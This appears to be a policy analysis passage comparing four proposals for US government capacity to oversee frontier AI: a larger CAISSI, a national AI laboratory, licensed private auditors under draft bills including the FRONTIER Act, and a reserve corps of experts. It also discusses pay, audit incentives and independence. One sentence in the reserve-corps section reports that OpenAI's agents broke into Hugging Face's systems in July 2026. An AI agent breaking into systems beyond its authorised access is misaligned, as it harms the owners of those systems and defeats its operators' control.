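The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new federally funded research and development center. The laboratory would study how to measure AI models, test foreign and American ones for security risks, and advise on export controls. Unlike a government office, it could compete with industry for staff.

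Pay for most government staff is capped at $195,200. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice that amount (about $390,000), and senior researchers often receive five times the cap (nearly $1 million) or more.

The proposal is for a prototype and then a full laboratory. The prototype would have dozens of researchers and support staff and might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As a guide to the size of the full laboratory, the Federation of American Scientists points to the Software Engineering Institute, an existing federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

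That budget comes to about $186,000 per person, including offices and equipment, which is less than the federal salary cap. The laboratory would be free to pay more, but it could not match industry pay on this scale without a larger budget. If its staff earned $390,000 on average and overheads followed IFP's formula, $130 million would pay for roughly 185 people and leave nothing for computing.

The Federation of American Scientists expects some researchers to accept lower pay in return for interesting problems and the freedom to publish, and notes that many have looked for university jobs at much lower salaries. This is plausible, but an FFRDC normally needs its sponsor's clearance to publish. A researcher who saw the administration stop CAISSI from publishing its assessments might doubt that they would be free to publish at an FFRDC.

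Setting up a centre typically takes 12 to 18 months from the public notice. For example, the Commerce Department announced its cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the contract to run it in September 2014. An AI model released when a centre was announced would be old by the time the centre opened.

The Commerce Department must also show that it has enough expertise to evaluate the laboratory's work. Most of its AI expertise is in CAISI, whose staff a laboratory that paid more would most want to hire. The Bureau of the Budget described the same problem in 1962. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a larger CAISI oversee the laboratory and exchange staff with it. That could work, but Congress would have to pay for both, because a laboratory that replaced CAISI to save money would have nobody competent to supervise it.

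### Licensed outside auditors

The draft Act would also create a market for private auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. A company would need one if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. CAISSI would license the auditors. The first audit would be due within a year of the law's passage, and further audits would follow every six months.

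Auditors could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and their reports would have to list anything the company withheld. METR had much less access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in 2026. If an auditor concluded that a company's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have seven days to tell the Attorney General.

Companies, not taxpayers, would pay most of the cost, but they would also choose their own auditors, who would have a reason to be lenient to keep their clients. The draft requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, which addresses shares and side contracts but not the audit fee. Congress could remove the incentive to be lenient by having CAISSI assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

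The auditor also has to judge whether a company's safety measures are adequate, and the draft counts them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because that depends on how much danger the public should accept, a judgement ministers normally answer for.

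### Who checks the audits

CAISSI would read the reports, and could order a second audit or revoke a licence. A simple calculation shows how much depends on its staff. Suppose that an auditor saves *s* by doing careless work and would lose future profits of *V* if it lost its licence. CAISSI orders a second audit in a share *r* of cases, and that audit exposes careless work with probability *d*. Carelessness pays if

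*s > r × d × V*.

With invented figures of 10% for *r*, 50% for *d* and $20 million for *V*, an auditor gains from carelessness that saves it more than $1 million. If CAISSI ordered a second audit in half of all cases, the saving would have to exceed $5 million. But under the draft the developer would also hire the second auditor, which could lower *d*. CAISSI would need staff who can recognise weak work, so it cannot outsource that expertise along with the audits.

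The threat of lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed auditors, because the draft protects them from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited, unless the victims can prove wilful misconduct. Without that protection, few firms might enter the market. The scheme would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, which gives firms less reason to build an expert team.

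In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the audit rules as the FRONTIER Act. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The bill's top tier covers companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation. Only these companies would need a licensed auditor for continuing assessment. Large developers below that level would be audited yearly on whether they followed their own safety plans.

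The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, even inside the company that made it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that whoever holds this power will need an office capable of using it.

Supporters see the auditors' flexibility as the main advantage. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill does not write technical standards into law, because testing methods change quickly. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the licensed-auditor model, also favours competition between auditors, but wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Transformer notes that the June draft would not require companies to follow their auditors' recommendations. OpenAI supports mandatory audits,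 according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

A shortage of auditors could cause delays. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a political commentary by Amuse on X, warns that the scheme needs more than a handful of qualified firms. To address this, the bill would have GAO examine the auditor market every year, which would reveal a shortage but not fix it.

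Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His rival bill, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, and possibly 30 more. A company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. But it could release the model if the agency missed its deadline, so a shortage of government staff would weaken this system too.

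Illinois has passed a law that will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of Illinois, New York and California. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Any federal bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

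### Reserve experts for a crisis

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, because most people who could help in an AI emergency work outside government. Members would come from companies, universities, federally funded research and development centres, and non-profits. They would keep their jobs, take part in joint exercises perhaps twice a year, and serve the government for up to 130 days a year when called.

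The plan's main advantage is that members would get security clearances in advance. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more. The corps would therefore take about a year to become fully useful, but could then send people within days.

The Institute for Law & AI gives no total cost, but a small corps would be cheap. A new Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost about $1 million. Calling them up for 20 days at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale would add about $3 million. Exercises and a permanent office would cost extra. The America First Policy Institute suggests spending $100 million on a similar reserve at the Pentagon.

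The main difficulty is that employers may need their experts most during the same crisis for which the government calls them up. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The people who best understood those agents worked at OpenAI, which needed them for its own response. If the government had called them up, they would have been investigating their employer, whose shares some of them presumably owned. If it had called up experts from rival companies instead, they might have seen OpenAI's trade secrets.

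The Institute for Law & AI suggests job protection like that of military reservists, and barriers that keep members out of decisions affecting their employers. Job protection may be enough for a university researcher. The barriers are less satisfactory because they could exclude the person who knows most about the failing system. Non-citizens, who make up a large share of America's AI experts, cannot get security clearances.

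The corps would also need officials who know which experts to call and what to ask them. The Institute for Law & AI warns that federal hiring managers may not know enough about AI to choose specialists quickly, and recommends that agencies first list the AI experts they already employ. It considers several agencies that could host the corps. The Department of Homeland Security has the most relevant emergency powers, but researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it. CAISI's parent agency understands the technology but has little experience handling crises.

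### The four designs compared

None of these designs has operated as proposed, so the ratings below are judgements about how each would probably work. Access to secret data covers classified government information and companies' internal records.

| | Larger CAISSI | National AI Laboratory | Licensed auditors | Reserve corps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Poor: federal caps apply, though the draft Act would raise them | Fair: no federal cap, but the suggested budget would not match industry pay for 700 people | Good: private firms set salaries and charge developers | Fair: federal rates when called up, but members keep their main jobs |
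| Speed | Good: the centre exists and could hire within months | Poor: 12 to 18 months to set up | Poor: needs a law and licensing rules, then up to a year for the first audits | Fair: about a year to clear members, then days |
| Independence from companies | Fair: public money, but companies can refuse access | Fair: strict conflict rules, but the same need for companies' consent | Poor: the developer chooses and pays the auditor | Poor: many members would work for AI companies |
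| Independence from ministers | Poor: the White House can remove its director and restrict its reports | Fair: a separate employer, but the sponsor controls funding and publication | Good: ministers do not employ the auditors, though the Commerce Department can revoke licences | Fair: members have other jobs, but officials decide whom to call and what to ask |
| Access to secret data | Good: it can work with other agencies on classified systems, and companies share models voluntarily | Good: cleared staff could see government data, but company data would need consent | Fair: a legal right to company records, but usually no security clearance | Fair: clearances in advance, but no automatic right to company records |
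| Institutional memory | Fair: permanent staff, but frequent changes of director | Good: agreements last up to five years and sponsors usually renew them | Fair: firms must keep audit records for five years, but developers can change firms | Poor: members leave when the crisis ends |
| Power to act | Poor: it can only advise, though the draft Act would guarantee it a hearing | Poor: it could only advise its sponsor | Fair: auditors could alert the Attorney General but not force a company to change | Poor: members would work under the agency that called them |
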